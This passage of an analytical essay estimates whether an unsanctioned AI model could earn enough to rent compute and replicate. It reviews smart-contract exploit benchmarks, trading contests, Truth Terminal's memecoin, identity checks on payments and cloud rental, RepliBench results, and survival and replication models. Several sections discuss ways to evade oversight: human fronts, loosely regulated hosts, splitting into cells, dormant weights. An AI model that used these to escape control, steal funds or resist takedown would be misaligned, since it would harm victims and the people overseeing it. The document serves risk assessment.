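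### Have better models changed the result?

Models improved quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting known types of flaw, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which is about six months older. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 12 thefts too recent to be in its training data (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). With eight attempts at each, it succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation.

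In a test from March, however, none of 110 attempts made a profit. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gave five agents 22 recent thefts to reproduce. The agents had no hints and had to assemble the necessary tokens themselves, whereas SCONE-bench originally gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's own currency. In a separate test, the best agent recognised 65% of the flaws. Mythos Preview is a stronger model than any that Peng and colleagues tried, so their result is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do, but it shows that the generous conditions in other tests may help agents a lot.

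Huang and colleagues' results are more useful for judging costs. When they told agents which function contained the flaw and what kind it was, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million across 200 cases, spending $2.39 per case on inference. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case. An unsanctioned model would not get that help. When GPT-5.5 had to find the faulty function itself, it succeeded about half the time. Still, the gap between the two models is small, so a stolen closed model would have little advantage here over an agent that buys cheap tokens.

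All four studies used contracts with known flaws, so none of them updates the figure of eight cents per scan. If a newer model found ten times as many flaws among the same 2,849 contracts, at the same average value, it would take in about $200 a day. That would roughly pay for one copy buying tokens around the clock, but for only 11% to 15% of the rent of a B200 node.

An average based on two finds may also miss the most important possibility, a single very large theft. The mean profit in Huang and colleagues' collection was $2.1 million, more than forty times the median, and one theft of that size would rent a node for three to four years. Xiao and colleagues found that a flaw's value depended on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful link to how complicated the contract was. A model could therefore make a large profit from a simple mistake, although most other searchers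 will already have read a contract with millions in it.

An agent could run out of money before it found anything. With $600, Sami's starting money, it could pay for about 490 scans at $1.22 each. At the success rate of the 2025 scan, that would give it a 29% chance of finding anything. For a 90% chance, it would need about $4,000.

Flaws in smart contracts also account for only a small share of stolen cryptocurrency. The security firm Hacken, cited by Cointelegraph, counted $764 million stolen in the second quarter of 2026 and traced 88% of it to stolen keys and compromised infrastructure. That leaves at most $89 million for flaws in contracts, or about $1 million a day split among all attackers worldwide. This would pay for several hundred nodes, but the well-funded groups presumably take much of it.

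### Trading with real money

Trading is legal in itself and doesn't depend on finding a flaw to exploit. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the aim was to find out whether a model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance". The final balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and are presumably net of trading fees.

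| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. By ForkLog's figures, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

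Qwen made roughly $130 to $150 a day, several times what Sami spent, but this could easily have been luck. A week before the contest ended, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, though most of those gains disappeared within days. *Zero alpha*, a blog post on the contest, found that random trades in the same coins, at a similar frequency and with similar borrowing, would match the leader's gain before that drop about 10% of the time. Among six independent random traders, at least one would match it 47% of the time.

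A second contest makes it look even less likely that skill explains the returns. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* followed agents built on ten families of models through six weeks of live currency trading. Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the best returns, and GLM and GPT roughly broke even. DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, lost substantially, as did MiniMax and Claude. Qwen did well in both contests, but with this many models, one might well do so by chance.

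A widely available AI model is unlikely to make a steady profit from trading. Traders make money by spotting prices that are wrong, and their trades push those prices towards the right ones. If the model can spot an error, so can everyone else who runs it, and the first to trade will remove most of the opportunity. Anyone who trades after that is making an even bet and paying fees. An agent with no skill that trades five times the value of its account each day, and pays 0.05% of each trade in fees, would lose 0.25% of its money a day to fees, or about 60% in a year.

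Some trading firms make steady profits, but they rely on advantages such as fast connections to exchanges, private data and cheap borrowing, none of which comes with a model's weights. A stolen model that was clearly better than anything on sale might have an advantage for a few months, but it would still need capital. At a return of 10% a year after all trading costs, which would be impressive, it would need $4.9 million to $6.7 million in capital to pay for a B200 node, or about $110,000 to cover Sami's $30 a day. Trading could therefore help a model that already had a lot of money, but it is a poor way for one with a few hundred dollars to start.

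### Truth Terminal and its memecoin

Truth Terminal, the AI agent with the largest known fortune, got it from gifts. The artist Andy Ayrey released the chatbot on X in 2024 to post crude jokes and invented religion. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Arkham (2024). That sum alone would have paid for about a month's rental of a B200 node, or four and a half years of Sami's inference.

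The larger gain came in October, when an anonymous person created a memecoin called GOAT, based on the bot's posts, and sent some to its wallet. A memecoin is a token that people buy as a joke or a bet. After another user encouraged Truth Terminal to discuss the coin, the bot began to promote it, and people rushed to buy it. IQ.wiki reports that the coin's total value passed $400 million, which made the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth more than $832,000. Creators of other AI-themed coins followed, and Index.vn puts the wallet at about $40 million six months after Andreessen's gift.

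At late-2026 rents, $40 million would pay for a B200 node for 60 to 82 years. But most of that sum was the market value of unsold memecoins. Memecoins have no earnings behind them, so their price depends on finding new buyers, and selling a large amount drives the price down. Another memecoin later overtook GOAT as the bot's largest holding, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*.

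Truth Terminal also had no control over the money. Ayrey announced that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey arranged the private sale of Truth Terminal's holdings of one coin, Fartcoin, on the condition that the buyers held the tokens "responsibly". Truth Terminal would have needed Ayrey's approval to pay a hosting bill.

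It is hard to say how much of this came from the bot's own efforts. One investor, who stood to gain if the coin rose, told Unchained that GOAT had a "sustained marketing engine" because the bot could promote it without paid influencers, and that the number of holders had grown from 4,000 to 40,000. Truth Terminal's posts were clearly part of the appeal, but people created the coin, traded it and spread the story, and a famous billionaire had already drawn attention to the bot. Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* describes investors at the time combining AI and crypto, technology's two most fashionable subjects.

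An unsanctioned model could issue a token too, and unlike Truth Terminal it could hold the wallet itself. One famous success isn't enough to estimate its expected income, because nobody has counted the bots whose tokens attracted no buyers. That success would also be hard to repeat, because by the autumn of 2026 an agent asking for money was no longer a novelty.

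## Could it get paid and rent machines without a legal identity?

Truth Terminal could not spend its fortune because a person controlled the wallet. An unsanctioned model might control its own money, but many of the businesses it would rely on to get paid and rent GPUs deal only with legal persons, meaning human beings and registered companies.

### From the client to the GPU

Suppose a client pays $200 for a freelance job. The money typically goes to the platform, through a payment processor (a company that handles card payments) and into the seller's bank account. If the company that rents the seller its machines wants cryptocurrency, an exchange has to convert the money. The details below vary by company and country.

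| Business | What it typically checks | When it can hold the money | Cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platform | Name, tax details, often an identity document | Before earnings clear, or during a dispute or identity review | Commission, and days or weeks of waiting |
| Payment processor | Company registration, owner, bank account | After many refund demands or a sudden jump in sales | About 30 cents plus a percentage |
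| Bank | Government identity document or company papers | After a fraud report, a court order or a suspicious transfer | Small fees, but no account without papers |
| Exchange | Much the same as a bank | Before a withdrawal, or when coins appear to come from a crime | Trading and withdrawal fees |
| Cloud provider | Payment card and contact details, more for large orders | It can stop the machines and keep a prepayment while it investigates | Deposits, and limits on new accounts |

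Banks make these checks because many countries legally require them to vet customers and report suspicious transactions, as Lawfare explains. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) adds that card networks ask for a company registration and a tax number, and calls such barriers "insurmountable" for autonomous agents. Under an EU directive known as DAC7, freelance platforms must collect their sellers' names, addresses and tax numbers. If a seller has not supplied them after two reminders and 60 days, the platform must close the account or withhold payment.

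The fees are bearable on a large job. If the platform takes 10%, the payment processor takes 3% plus 30 cents, and the exchange takes 1%, a $200 job leaves about $173. On a $5 poster, the same fees take about a fifth of the price.

Delayed payment is a bigger problem. If earnings take two weeks to arrive, a model on a B200 node has to cover $18,600 to $25,600 in rent while it waits, and an agent with Sami's expenses has to cover $420.

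That $420 is also at risk. An agent that just covers its costs always has two weeks' income waiting to be paid out, and loses it if the platform closes the account. Even if the agent opened another account the same day, it would wait two more weeks for money. Covering both gaps would take $840, more than Sami's starting $600. Some holds last much longer than two weeks. PayPal's terms have long allowed it to keep a restricted customer's balance for up to 180 days. A human seller can often end a hold by sending documents, which a model without a legal identity does not have.

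### What a cryptocurrency wallet changes

A model could receive, hold and spend cryptocurrency without anyone's approval. It would need a wallet, which consists of a secret number used to sign payments and a matching public number that identifies the account. Any computer can generate the pair in an instant.

Xu argues that this could free agents from human intermediaries altogether. In the proposed system, GPU owners list their machines on a blockchain, agents bid for time, and a smart contract pays the owners from the agents' own wallets. Agents would pay with cryptocurrency they had earned, so no bank would be involved.

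But the customers would also have to pay in cryptocurrency. Most people who commission a logo expect to pay by card and trust a platform to refund them if the work is bad. Xu proposes replacing the platform with a smart contract that holds the payment until the seller proves it has done the job. This works for a calculation that a program can check, but not for a logo, because a person has to judge its quality.

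The wallet is more useful for income that is already in cryptocurrency, such as mining rewards or the proceeds of smart-contract theft and most investment fraud. Some of this money can still be frozen. Many traders use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay worth a dollar, and the companies that issue the two largest, Tether and Circle, can block their coins at any address. Nobody can block bitcoin this way, but its price can fall sharply after a model is paid and before its rent is due.

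Some sellers of tokens, small servers and GPU time accept cryptocurrency, but they can still ask who owns the wallet.

### Payment standards for software agents

The best-known payment standard for agents is x402, which the American exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. The small marketplaces where agents sell services to one another are based on it. It is named after 402, the web's error code for "payment required", which was reserved in the 1990s but hardly used.

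An agent requests something from a server, such as a search result. The server replies with the code, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and repeats the request. The server confirms the payment, typically through an outside service, and sends the result. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller.

Very small sales are practical on the cheaper blockchain networks, where Xu puts fees at fractions of a cent. An average step on Kimi K3 costs just under seven cents. A fee of a tenth of a cent would be about 1.5% of that price, while a payment processor's minimum fee of 30 cents would be more than four times the price.

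Other standards require a human customer. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, an agent carries a signed record of what its user authorised it to buy, and Visa and Mastercard have schemes that link an agent's purchases to a cardholder. An unsanctioned model has no user to authorise its purchases. If shops and hosts adopt these standards more widely than x402, buying things will become easier for agents in general but may become harder for an unsanctioned model.

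### Small servers and large nodes

The choice of supplier also depends on what the model needs to rent. An agent that buys its tokens needs only a small server, which costs perhaps $2 a day. Companies rent these out in huge numbers through automatic sign-up pages and can't spend much time on a customer who pays $60 a month.

A B200 node rents for $40,000 to $55,000 a month, so the seller has reason to have a salesperson talk to the customer. When GPUs are scarce, sellers also prefer long contracts, which somebody has to sign. Marketplaces for individual owners' GPUs fall somewhere in between.

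Chip makers may also check who rents their chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia requires specialist GPU clouds to name their customers, and say how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published the requirement. If the report is right, these clouds have a commercial reason to prefer customers they can name.

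These obstacles are greatest for a stolen closed model, because it has to rent the kind of machine whose providers are most likely to question their customers.

### What the law requires of cloud providers

American cloud providers have no general duty to verify their customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 comment in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, says that providers probably know something about their large customers but aren't required to check them or tell the government about them. It cites Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which Reuters journalists discovered by reading Chinese procurement documents.

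In January 2021, a US executive order told the Commerce Department to propose such a duty. Three years later, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring companies that rent out computing to identify their foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed and never enacted.

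Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive and that sophisticated attackers would get past them with false identities, The Record reported. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) noted that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, used valid accounts, and warned that the checks could divert effort from finding abuse. These objections are weaker when applied to an agent with a few hundred dollars, which lacks a state's resources.

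Congress has since taken up the matter as part of US competition with China. A January 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would make cloud companies find out whether certain foreign entities were training AI models in American data centres. The same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government treat remote use of a chip as an export. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies had operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing was not an export. The act then needed the Senate's approval, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July.

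One binding rule arrived on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

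A B200 rates about 36,000 points, so a node of eight has 288,000, or 2.4% of the threshold. The limit is equivalent to about 41 nodes, which would rent for $55,000 to $75,000 a day. It applies to companies from particular countries, and an unsanctioned model has no headquarters. The rule could still affect a model indirectly, because a data centre that asks all its tenants who owns them would also ask the model, and no truthful answer would satisfy a compliance department.

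Some other countries go further. Since 2022 India has required data centres, cloud companies and hosts of small virtual servers to record customers' verified names and addresses and keep them for at least five years after the service ends. Cloud customers in mainland China have to register under their real names. The EU's main cybersecurity law for cloud companies, NIS2, mostly covers how they protect their systems and has few rules on who may rent them. A model could in principle rent machines in a country with looser rules, so a strict rule mainly protects machines in the country that has it.

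### How well models do on tests of these skills

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether models have the skills to obtain money and machines. Its RepliBench consists of 20 tests related to self-replication, including passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

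In the tests, models did best at obtaining computing and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The first result is surprising because, in the trials with real money, bot checks stopped the agents on ordinary websites even though people had opened the accounts for them. The most likely explanation is that the tests are easier. The Institute describes them as simplified versions of the real actions and judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled environments. A real platform can also change its checks after a failure, ask for a video call or close an account weeks later.

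A model would have to pass several such stages in a row without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would get through all four 13% of the time. Retrying would help with careless mistakes, but not if the model were asked for a passport, since it wouldn't have one. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

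These results date from the third quarter of 2025. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and would presumably score higher, but higher scores would be better evidence of competence than of access, because greater capability doesn't give a model a legal identity.

Developers are giving agents more direct control of money. The Institute classified more than 1,000 public connectors, published between December 2024 and July 2025, that link agents to financial tools. Earlier connectors often only let an agent read data, but a growing share of the new ones let it make transfers or trades. Most of these tools presumably act through somebody's account, so they help an agent with a sponsor more than an agent without one.

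### Relying on a person

The simplest way for a model to operate under a legal identity is to find a human partner. Xu notes that even an agent operating through a company or trust would depend on the people who direct it.

A partner would want to be paid. If they charged $20 a day for an hour of paperwork, that would add two thirds to the costs of an agent that spends $30 a day, but at most 1.5% to those of a model renting a B200 node. If the partner instead took a fifth of all income, the break-even point would rise by a quarter in both cases, from $30 to $37.50 a day for the agent and from $1,330 to about $1,660 a day for a model renting a node at the low end of the price range.

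The partner could also keep the money, because the accounts would be in the partner's name and a model can't sue. The model could threaten to leave, but it would then lose access to the accounts. The police could also question the partner, whom they could trace through bank and platform records.

Deceiving someone avoids having to pay them a wage but adds a different risk, because they may discover the truth at any time. In the Missouri case, the account that the FBI got frozen belonged to someone deceived in this way.

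If a model can earn more than it costs to run, a willing person can run a copy openly as a business, with a bank account and computing at ordinary prices, and keep the surplus. For open-weight models, this is legal as long as the work itself is legal. Such businesses would compete with any model operating on its own, and their lower costs would make it harder for that model to support itself.

### Is buying compute easy or hard to restrict?

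The May 2024 post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* calls for a nonproliferation treaty and describes open-source AI as a severe threat. People who share this concern still disagree about whether governments could stop a model from buying compute once it had money.

Those who think such a model could be cut off from compute point out that, although crime may be hard to prevent, every GPU is a physical object with an owner. There are also far fewer sellers of large nodes than potential victims of fraud. And a model that runs more copies does more business, leaves more records and is easier to find.

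Those who doubt that governments could cut a model off argue that companies and individuals in many countries already own GPUs that nobody tracks. Governments would have to control the rental of single nodes almost everywhere, and one permissive country could be enough to keep the model running. One participant in the debate reported renting three nodes of eight H100s each in the previous week without any identity check. But that participant was a person, and if they paid by card, the host may not have needed to check their identity because a bank already had.

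*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) is about Chinese companies, but it gives further reasons to expect vetting to miss some customers. The US export-control bureau already struggles to police physical chips, so cloud providers would have to do most of the vetting, and they would pass on the cost. Providers could inspect what their customers run but generally say they don't, partly for privacy. Tan suggests focusing the vetting on known restricted companies and on customers whose computing exceeds a threshold.

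Much of the disagreement is about scale. Even people who expect a model to be hard to eliminate generally don't expect it to obtain a large share of the world's GPUs. A threshold suited to training runs would catch a model trying to grow to hundreds of nodes but miss one running on a single node. A closed model with 5,000 GB of weights, over six times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro's, would need four B200 nodes, costing $5,300 to $7,300 a day, and would still use less than a tenth of the amount in the November rule. To catch an even smaller operation, such as an agent that buys $30 of tokens a day, a government would have to extend identity checks to sellers of tokens, whose legitimate customers include many hobbyists.

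Incomplete restrictions can still matter because they raise prices. If checks pushed a model towards sellers who charged 50% more, a B200 node would cost it about $2,000 to $2,740 a day, and Sami's $30 would become $45. Neither could pass the increase on to clients, because clients could hire a competitor with a bank account.

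## Would it last long enough to break even, or to multiply?

A model that had found a host and earned more than it spent could still go broke if its income was too irregular to cover each day's rent.

### How long the money lasts

Runway is how long the money in hand lasts at the current rate of loss:

runway = balance ÷ daily loss

A self-hosted model that paid $1,500 a day for a B200 node and earned nothing would spend $10,000 in just under a week. An agent with Sami's costs of $30 a day could run for eleven months on the same sum. Without outside money, Sami's $600 would have lasted only about 20 days.

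Even income that doesn't cover costs makes the money last longer. If the self-hosted model earned $1,000 a day, it would lose $500 a day and last 20 days. Once average income exceeds cost, the balance grows on average and the formula no longer applies, but the model can still run out of money if its income is low for a while early on.

### The chance of ever running out

Suppose a model starts with a balance B. Its daily surplus (income minus cost) averages m, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day strays from that average. A standard result in probability theory gives the chance that the balance ever reaches zero:

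chance of running out = exp(−2mB ÷ s²)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The inputs are illustrative. With an average surplus of $200 a day and a standard deviation of $3,000, a model that starts with $10,000 has a 64% chance of running out of money at some point, even though it makes money on average. Those failures would come after 50 days on average. If the model starts with $50,000, the chance of running out falls to 11%.

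To lose $20,000, the model must first lose $10,000 and then lose another $10,000. The chance of that is 64% of 64%, or 41%. Each extra $10,000 in the starting balance reduces the risk by the same proportion, so the model would need to start with about $67,000 to get it below 5%.

A few big payments are enough to produce a standard deviation of $3,000, even when the average surplus is only $200. In each row of the next table, a model pays $1,500 a day in rent and earns an average of $1,700 a day, in payments that arrive at random times.

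| Size of each payment | Average wait | Standard deviation per day | Chance of running out with $10,000 | With $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (the median freelance project) | 3 hours | $580 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| $5,300 | 3 days | $3,000 | 64% | 11% |
| $59,556 (the median ransom in 2025) | 35 days | $10,100 | 96% | 82% |

A model that relies on occasional large thefts therefore needs far more savings than one with a steady stream of small jobs, even if both models earn the same on average. Halving the standard deviation from $3,000 to $1,500 cuts the first risk from 64% to 17%, as much as quadrupling the balance would.

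The formula assumes that each day's result is independent of the previous day's, that the average never changes, and that no single result is large compared with the balance. The last assumption fails for the ransom row, but an exact calculation for payments of fixed size gives nearly the same answers. The formula also assumes that the model saves its whole surplus and can't borrow.

Real income would probably be riskier, because bad days come in runs. For example, a suspended account can stop all payments for weeks. If half of each day's deviation from the average carried over to the next day, the chance that a model starting with $10,000 would run out of money would rise from 64% to about 86%. Competitors could also reduce the average surplus over time, and a model whose average surplus stayed at zero or below would eventually run out.

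### How long before somebody shuts it down

A model with plenty of money can still lose its host or its accounts. The takedown rate, h, is how often this happens on average. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every day, however long the copy has been running:

chance of lasting t days = exp(−h × t)

With one takedown every 30 days on average, a copy has a 79% chance of lasting a week, 37% of lasting a month and 5% of lasting three months. Its chance of lasting a year is about one in 200,000. A copy that cost $3,000 to start and earns a surplus of $200 a day needs 15 days to break even, and has a 61% chance of lasting that long.

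Nobody knows the real rate, because nobody has observed a self-funding model that others were trying to remove. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that there is extensive research on preventing a loss of control but very little on how to respond after one.

*Personality self-replicators* lists several parties that could stop an agent. A host can close its server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and financial companies can cut off its money. Someone could also exploit a security flaw in the program that runs it. The rates of independent risks like these add up, so if each of the four stopped the agent once every 120 days on average, together they would stop it about once every 30 days. But each party has to notice the agent first, and a small agent looks much like any other web application that calls a language model.

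A host that did notice might keep quiet. In the *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast by Alvin Anestrand, a cloud provider finds an advanced model running on its machines. Someone there copies the weights and sells access to them, because reporting the model would probably mean losing it without compensation. Even an honest host would lose a paying customer by shutting the model down.

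### When copies can pay for more copies

A lineage of copies can outlast any single copy. Qu and colleagues expect a lineage to persist if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down, and they have an agent copy itself once its savings exceed a "replication budget". They don't estimate either rate, but the rate of new copies follows from the agent's income.

Suppose each copy earns a surplus of m dollars a day and spends all of it on new copies, which cost K dollars each to start. It then starts m ÷ K copies a day, while takedowns remove it at a rate of h a day. The number of copies grows if m ÷ K is greater than h, or:

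m ÷ (K × h) > 1

The left-hand side is the number of new copies that an average copy pays for before it is taken down. If a copy earns a surplus of $200 a day, a new copy costs $3,000 to start, and copies last 30 days on average, then each copy can pay for a new one every 15 days and the ratio is two. Taken literally, these figures imply that the population would double every three weeks and that one copy would become more than 190,000 within a year.

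That growth estimate is much too high because it assumes that a new copy immediately starts paying for successors, a fraction at a time. In practice, it would have to save for 15 days first, and it might lose those savings in a takedown. The average copy would then pay for about 1.5 others. After a year, the expected population would be fewer than 100, and about 65% of lineages that began with a single copy would eventually die out.

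The table shows how the simple ratio responds to changes in the inputs, again assuming $1,700 of income and $1,500 of rent a day.

| Change | New copies per copy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Income falls by 6%, to $1,600 a day | 1.0 |
| Rent rises by 10%, to $1,650 a day | 0.5 |
| Start-up cost doubles, to $6,000 | 1.0 |
| Takedowns come every 15 days | 1.0 |
| Each new copy also receives $10,000 in reserve | 0.46 |

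The surplus matters most because it is a small difference between two large numbers, income and costs. A 6% fall in income does as much damage as doubling the takedown rate. But the takedown rate is the hardest input to estimate, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

In the last row, a self-hosted model has two poor options for funding a new copy. The $3,000 start-up cost covers only two days of rent, so a copy given nothing more would almost certainly fail before its first customer paid. A copy with a $10,000 reserve would still have a 64% chance of running out of money, and the reserve alone is enough to bring the ratio below one.

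Failed attempts also raise the cost. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that models trying to replicate struggle particularly with identity checks. If each attempt cost $3,000 and only 13% succeeded, as in the earlier four-stage example, each success would cost about $23,000 and the ratio would be 0.26.

The condition is much easier to meet for an agent that buys its tokens, because a new copy needs only about 50 kilobytes of files, a small server and some money for tokens. If a new copy cost $20 to start, a surplus of $1 a day over a lifetime of 30 days would give a ratio of 1.5. The obstacle is earning that surplus, since Sami lost more than $29 a day.

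### Many small copies or a few large ones

A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects these agents to split their money among many copies. For example, an agent could give one copy enough cryptocurrency for 500 million tokens, or 100 copies enough for 5 million each. A thief who emptied one wallet would then leave the other 99 copies running. But 5 million tokens cover only about 37 average steps of agent work, so each copy would have to start earning almost at once.

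Under the formula for running out of money, splitting the money among copies doesn't change the chance that at least one survives. This assumes that all the copies earn the same average surplus, with the same ups and downs, and that their results are independent. If a hundred copies each start with a hundredth of the money, the chance that they all fail is the same as the chance that one copy with all the money fails. Splitting would still protect the lineage against theft and takedowns.

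Copies of one agent may not fail independently, since they have the same weaknesses. If a freelance platform learned to recognise one of them, it could close all their accounts in a day. A shared wallet would let copies that earned more cover the compute bills of those that earned less, but anyone who seized or froze it would stop them all.

Collaboration could make larger groups more successful. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that grow in number by breaking into machines or recruiting other AI systems. Each period, the group loses a fraction μ of its members to takedowns, exhausted compute budgets and other causes. If an attempt to expand succeeds, the group gains κ new members for each existing one. On average, the group grows only if its chance of success exceeds μ ÷ κ.

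For agents that work alone, this threshold does not depend on group size. If they collaborate, a larger group succeeds more often, so a group that would shrink at one size could grow at a larger one. In one illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to maintain their numbers. The tipping point in the model is then about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 would wrongly conclude that the agents could not spread.

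Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and do not claim that current agents are near such a threshold. The model also assumes that machines never become scarce and that larger groups are no easier to detect. Agents that live on earned income would probably each earn less as their number grew, because they would compete for the same customers. If each additional copy reduced every copy's surplus by $1 a day, the ratio in the earlier example would fall from 2 to 1 at about 100 copies, and growth would stop there.

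*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents produce offspring. Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a company that sells decentralised computing, created the experiment. Each agent has a cryptocurrency token, and people who own the token vote on the characteristics of the agent's offspring. An agent "dies" if the token's total value falls too low, and the agent's remaining money goes to its parent. Survival depends on what speculators will pay for the token, so an agent can thrive without earning its running costs from customers.

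### Waiting for cheaper compute

A model that can't pay for its compute could still survive as stored weights. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the 800 GB of DeepSeek V4-Pro's weights would cost $16 a month, while a node to run them costs at least $40,000 a month. The $10,000 that runs a self-hosted model for a week would pay for more than fifty years of storage. An open-weight model needs even less money, since other people already keep its weights online.

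But stored weights can't start themselves. A person, another copy that is still running, or a simple program that watches GPU prices from a $2-a-day server would have to rent a machine and start the model. The program would also have to keep running. If it went down once a year on average, it would have less than a 1% chance of running for five years without a failure.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, imagines agents whose programs and wallets are stored on a blockchain. An agent freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, and anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. The blockchain preserves the agent's program as long as people keep the network running, but the language model still needs GPUs. A stranger could also just as easily spend the money on starting a new agent with a better model.

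Waiting also makes the model less competitive. Cheaper compute would reduce its rivals' costs too, and they would have newer models. GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, would be cheap to run today, but hardly anyone would pay for its work. Staying dormant is therefore a more plausible way to survive a crackdown for a few weeks than to become profitable years later.

### Would self-funding copies be a serious threat?

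In *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* (May 2024), Charbel-Raphael Segerie supposed that a GPU costs $1 an hour and argued that if an AI could continuously earn that much, its copies would multiply roughly exponentially and then level off, leaving something like "an endemic virus that is hard to shut down". After any clean-up, people could download the weights again, and a single copy hibernating on a private computer would be enough to restart the spread.

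Segerie concedes that early versions might be stupid enough for people to stop. But he estimates a 60% chance that AI able to replicate, hide and adapt fully would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

The $1 test is too easy, because an AI that earned exactly $1 an hour would have nothing left to pay for a second GPU and so would not multiply. A self-hosted model on a B200 node would also have to earn $55 to $76 an hour at late-2026 rents. The test is more relevant to agents that buy tokens, since Sami's spending of about $1.25 an hour is close to Segerie's figure.

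The AI researcher Richard Ngo took the opposite view in a reply to Segerie's post. He argued that self-funding copies would operate at the fringes of society, constantly evading people who wanted to shut them down. To remain relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models with far less computing power, and if they spent large sums, they would attract the police. Companies, meanwhile, would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. Ngo considers those models much more worrying if they are misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

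Ngo thinks superintelligent models could overcome all these obstacles. But for models of roughly human ability, Ngo sees replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is easier to measure than more dangerous abilities and tends to accompany them.

Other participants accepted much of this but thought removal would still be difficult. One imagined a model operating as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks that have survived large efforts to eliminate them. Dividing into cells helps only if the model can replace the ones it loses. If fifty independent cells lasted an average of 30 days each and none were replaced, the expected time until all were gone would be about four and a half months.

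In another reply, a participant suggested that if AI companies paused because their models had become dangerous, rogue copies might keep improving and catch up. Ngo answered that governments able to enforce such a pause could also restrict the copies' computing. The participant agreed that this would reduce the risk but thought that stopping every rogue copy might be considerably harder than slowing a few companies. The exchange was hypothetical in 2024, but it has mattered more since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI.

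Segerie also argues that natural selection would favour AIs that preserve themselves and resist control. Ngo calls the broader claim that natural selection favours AIs over humans "fairly weak". EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models a related case, the workforce that builds future AI. It leaves open whether uncooperative systems spread better than cooperative ones, and gives neither an advantage in its central estimate. An agent that helps its customers and obeys its host might well outlast one that cheats them, since fewer people would want to remove it.

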